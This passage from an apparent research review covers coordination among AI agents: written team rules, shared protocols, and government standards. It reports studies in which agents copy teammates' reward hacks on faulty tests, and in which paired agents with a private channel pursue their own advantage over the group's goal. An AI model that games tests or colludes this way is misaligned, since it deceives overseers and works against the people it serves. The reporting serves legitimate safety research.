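In Du and colleagues' Relic system, agents write their norms down as rules. When a software team of agents keeps running into the same problem, one agent proposes a rule that names the problem, the evidence and who must do what. At least two members have to support it and two have to approve it. Software then turns the rule into checks on later work. In one run, after repeated failures at the points where parts of a program connect, the team adopted a rule that any change there needed a review and up-to-date test results. An agent proposed the rule at step 12, and the team adopted it at step 21 and amended it twice.

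Du and colleagues tested whether such rules help agents that had no part in making them by giving a fixed set to new members working on new software. The members' programs passed 25.4% of the behavioural tests without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% with the same rules enforced by software. The last gain is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points.

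Relic also did well on a subset of 47 paired programming tasks from CooperBench, all run with Claude Opus 4.6. Two agents using Relic solved 28, one agent working alone solved 26, and two ordinary peers solved 13. The improvement over the single agent is too small to mean much, but the improvement over ordinary peers is large. That larger improvement cannot all be credited to learned rules, because Relic also changes how agents choose their next action.

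In all of these tests, the members shared one runtime, the software that schedules the agents' actions and checks their work. Agents from different companies usually don't share one. Companies could easily share the text of a rule, and text accounted for more than half of the gain. Enforcement would require a system that both companies' agents have to use, such as a shared code repository that rejects unreviewed changes. Du and colleagues leave rules between organisations to future work.

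### Agents also learn to cheat from each other

Groups of agents can pass on bad habits as well as good ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave teams of agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Agents could look at a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

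Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them in the record then cheated. Seeing the record may have both made cheating seem permissible and taught agents how to do it, because even a rejected cheat showed how to pass the test. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

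Models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. But the difference between models suggests that agents from different developers can respond in opposite ways to the same record, so a shared history of work will not necessarily give them shared norms.

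Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting a warning in the team chat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82% of agents cheating despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label. A team that learns from its own record would probably do better to hide rejected work than to label it and leave it visible.

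## Who could get developers to adopt common standards, and at what cost?

Many of the remedies discussed so far depend on several developers making the same choice, such as supporting one protocol or giving their agents the same written principles. No single developer can bring this about, so somebody has to organise it.

### What will companies supply without being asked?

Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to supply some of the infrastructure that groups of agents need and to neglect the rest. A communication protocol makes a company's agent more useful by letting it work with more partners, and that brings in revenue. Reporting an incident takes time and may embarrass the company, while much of the benefit goes to other developers, who can avoid the same failure. Companies may therefore provide too few tools for incident reporting and monitoring, and Hammond and colleagues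 think this shortfall could justify some government support.

The threat of lawsuits may not correct this. Courts often hold people liable only for failing to take reasonable care. If neither of two developers could reasonably have expected their agents to clash, neither may be liable. In the ambulance experiment, each model followed the driving rules it had learned, so it would be hard to say which developer had been careless.

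Companies that want a common protocol still have to settle on the same one. Dafoe and colleagues note that a large firm's commitment to a standard can draw the others in because it is hard to reverse. Once the firm has built its products on the standard, others can count on it to stay. Dafoe and colleagues compare such a firm to the anchor tenant of a new development.

Smaller firms could instead promise to adopt a standard once enough competitors had made the same promise, so that no firm would be at a disadvantage for moving first. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, another of Dafoe and colleagues' examples, works this way. US states pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but the pledges take effect only once enough states have joined.

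The history of MCP looks more like the single-firm route. Anthropic built the protocol to solve a problem for its own teams and published it in November 2024. A year later, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). This fits the incentive argument, under which companies adopt shared infrastructure when it makes their own products better.

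### What would each measure prevent?

**Minimum interoperability standards** would require agents to support a common way of connecting. This would prevent failures that occur because agents cannot exchange messages, but agents that met the standard could still misunderstand each other, like the booking agent that picks the wrong Springfield. Hammond and colleagues mainly want these standards to stop customers from getting stuck with one supplier, as users do on social networks.

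**Agent IDs** would let an agent identify the agent it is dealing with. Hammond and colleagues expect them to help with monitoring and trust. They could also prevent some wrong guesses about how a partner will behave. For example, a car that recognised another car's make could expect it to move left for an ambulance, but only if the manufacturer had published that rule.

**The ability to undo actions** would keep some clashes from doing lasting damage. If two coding agents overwrite each other's work, they can return to the last good version, but a car cannot undo a collision. Undoing also requires some coordination. If each coding agent withdraws its change to make room for the other's, both features disappear.

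**Joint tests of different developers' agents** could reveal incompatible behavior before it causes harm. Testing either ambulance model alone would have found nothing wrong. But the number of pairs grows quickly. Agents from 20 developers form 190 pairs, and each new version of one agent requires 19 new tests. Researchers are also still working out which multi-agent failures to test for.

Commercial secrecy is another obstacle, because companies may not want to expose unreleased agents to competitors. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange the tests, for example through AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Secrecy matters less for products already on sale. Hayler and colleagues, for instance, paired models from four competing developers. But customers may already rely on the agents by the time such tests are run.

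### What has the industry built?

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. Its first projects were MCP, an agent framework called goose from the payments company Block, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reports that A2A joined them in August 2026. One organisation now hosts both main protocols, and its backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

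The Agentic AI Foundation listed 49 members at its launch, 146 in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) and more than 250 by August. It also reported over 10,000 published MCP servers, the programs through which agents reach tools and data. These figures, like download counts, measure adoption, not whether agents coordinate better. Neither the launch announcement nor the February update gives results from any joint task. Researchers could test whether a protocol improves coordination by comparing agents with and without it, as Khatua and colleagues did for a simple message channel.

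AGENTS.md, a simple text file that gives coding agents guidance on a particular project, may help agents coordinate. Competing products such as OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot all use it, and more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted it by the foundation's launch. Project owners could use the file for written rules like those that helped new agents in Du and colleagues' experiment. For example, a rule could state which agent goes first when two try to edit the same file. The foundation says AGENTS.md makes agents "far more predictable" but gives no measurement.

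### What can agents not express in these protocols?

A shared protocol may let agents exchange messages without giving them a way to reach a joint decision. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked the specifications of five protocols for six capabilities that they consider necessary for a group of agents to govern itself. They rated a capability as supported, partial or absent, and gave no protocol a single "supported". Their ratings for MCP, A2A and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) were:

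| Capability | MCP | A2A | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting and removing members | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Structured debate | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Voting | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Recording minority views | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Passing decisions to a human | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| A tamper-evident record of the decision | Partial | Absent | Absent |

Suppose five agents have to decide whether a system's design meets a company's compliance rules. They can send their votes as text in A2A messages. But A2A has no standard way to mark a message as a vote, count the votes or check that enough agents took part, so each company has to write its own software for this.

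Some of these gaps matter more than others for agents with the same goal. A vote could settle an arbitrary choice, such as which naming scheme to use in a program, and a human could end a standoff between two agents waiting for each other. Recording minority views would help less, although it might let people find out later why a group chose badly.

The ratings are also strict. MCP lets a server ask a user for input, and an A2A task can pause until somebody supplies it, but Kang and Diponegoro rate human involvement as absent because neither protocol defines when a group's decision must go to a person. They acknowledge that developers can build the missing features on top of the protocols. A2A has a mechanism for adding extensions, but as of June 2026, they had found no governance extension for it. If companies build these features separately, their agents may end up with incompatible ways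 of making decisions.

### What do governments require?

In the United States, official work on agent standards relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative in February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars: industry-led standards, community-led open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Smooth interoperation is one of the initiative's aims, but none of the pillars mentions testing how different developers' agents work together.

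The center has since changed its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and collaborative research. That role would make it a natural host for joint tests if developers agreed to take part.

Work on agent IDs is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, is about how an organisation might identify the agents in its own systems. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project does not aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. Those could easily include an unfamiliar agent from another company. Work on agent IDs has continued since then,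 most recently in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

Some developers have not waited for NIST, and two of the other protocols that Kang and Diponegoro examined already deal with identity. The Agent Network Protocol uses decentralized identifiers, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, and ERC-8004 keeps public registries of agents and their reputations on a blockchain.

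NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, which include notifying the government and sharing information publicly. But its central definition covers agents that take significant actions without instruction and thereby compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. Two cars that each obey their instructions and together block an ambulance would not meet this definition, so a developer could follow the guidance fully and never report a case of miscoordination.

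State laws make some reporting compulsory. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 requires incident reports within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027. Both laws also require developers to publish safety frameworks. However, a developer can meet all these requirements without testing its agents alongside anyone else's.

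National rules have limited reach because developers, users and computing infrastructure are spread across many jurisdictions. Hammond and colleagues see a need for coordinated international oversight, which they say has traditionally been slow for AI.

### What could common standards cost?

Interoperability rules make it easier to leave a supplier, but they can tie everybody to the standard. Once thousands of products use one message format, even a clearly better one will be hard to get adopted, because companies gain little by switching alone. A2A's extensions partly address this problem by letting developers add new kinds of data and new task states without replacing the protocol. But an extension only helps if both agents support it, so too many extensions would bring back the fragmentation that the standard was meant to end.

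Shared components can also make agents fail together. Suppose an agent mishandles a certain situation 5% of the time, and a second agent acts as its backup. If their failures are independent, both fail only 0.25% of the time. If both failures come from the same flaw, both fail 5% of the time, and the backup adds nothing. When two agents must both succeed, independent failures would spoil 9.75% of their joint tasks, compared with 5% for a shared flaw. The shared flaw makes such pairs fail less often, but many pairs could fail at the same moment.

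Hammond and colleagues suggest recording which products depend on the same models, datasets and tools, so that people can see these risks in advance. Agents can also share a protocol while running on different models, which limits what they have in common. But if agents with the same base model really do predict each other more easily, using different models gives up that advantage. Sharing a text of principles carries a risk similar to that of sharing a model. If every car used Hayler and colleagues' text, the hesitation it caused at the bridge could appear at junctions everywhere.

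Outsiders may lose when insiders cooperate better. If agents came to refuse partners without a recognised ID, for example, hobbyists and small companies could be shut out. Dafoe and colleagues take this kind of harm seriously, but they hypothesise that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation directly benefits those who take part, while the harm to outsiders is a side effect, and that larger cooperative groups seem to have done better historically than smaller, parasitic ones. Because their argument depends on the gains being widely shared, it makes a much stronger case for standards that anyone can implement than for standards that a few large firms control.

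Some agents, such as two shops' pricing agents, ought to compete, and better coordination could help them collude. Withholding a protocol from them would not remove this risk. Dafoe and colleagues cite research suggesting that pricing algorithms may collude without explicit communication.

Private channels can lead agents to collude even in groups that are supposed to cooperate. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents joint tasks and let two members of each group talk in secret. Nobody told the pair to collude, yet most of the nineteen models showed some tendency to pursue the pair's advantage over the group's goal. In other experiments, agents often planned in their messages to collude but then chose harmless actions, so a monitor that reads only the messages would raise many false alarms. The experiments did not involve markets and provide little evidence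 about prices, but they are a reason to let the whole group see its members' messages.

Kang and Diponegoro cite an experiment in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cut collusion among language-model agents from 50% to 5.6% by imposing governance rules. Hammond and colleagues note that regulators may be able to weaken the incentive to collude in financial markets by reducing the smallest step by which a price can move. Both approaches target what agents do in a particular market, which makes more sense than restricting the protocol, because the same message format can carry a driving route or a proposal to fix prices.
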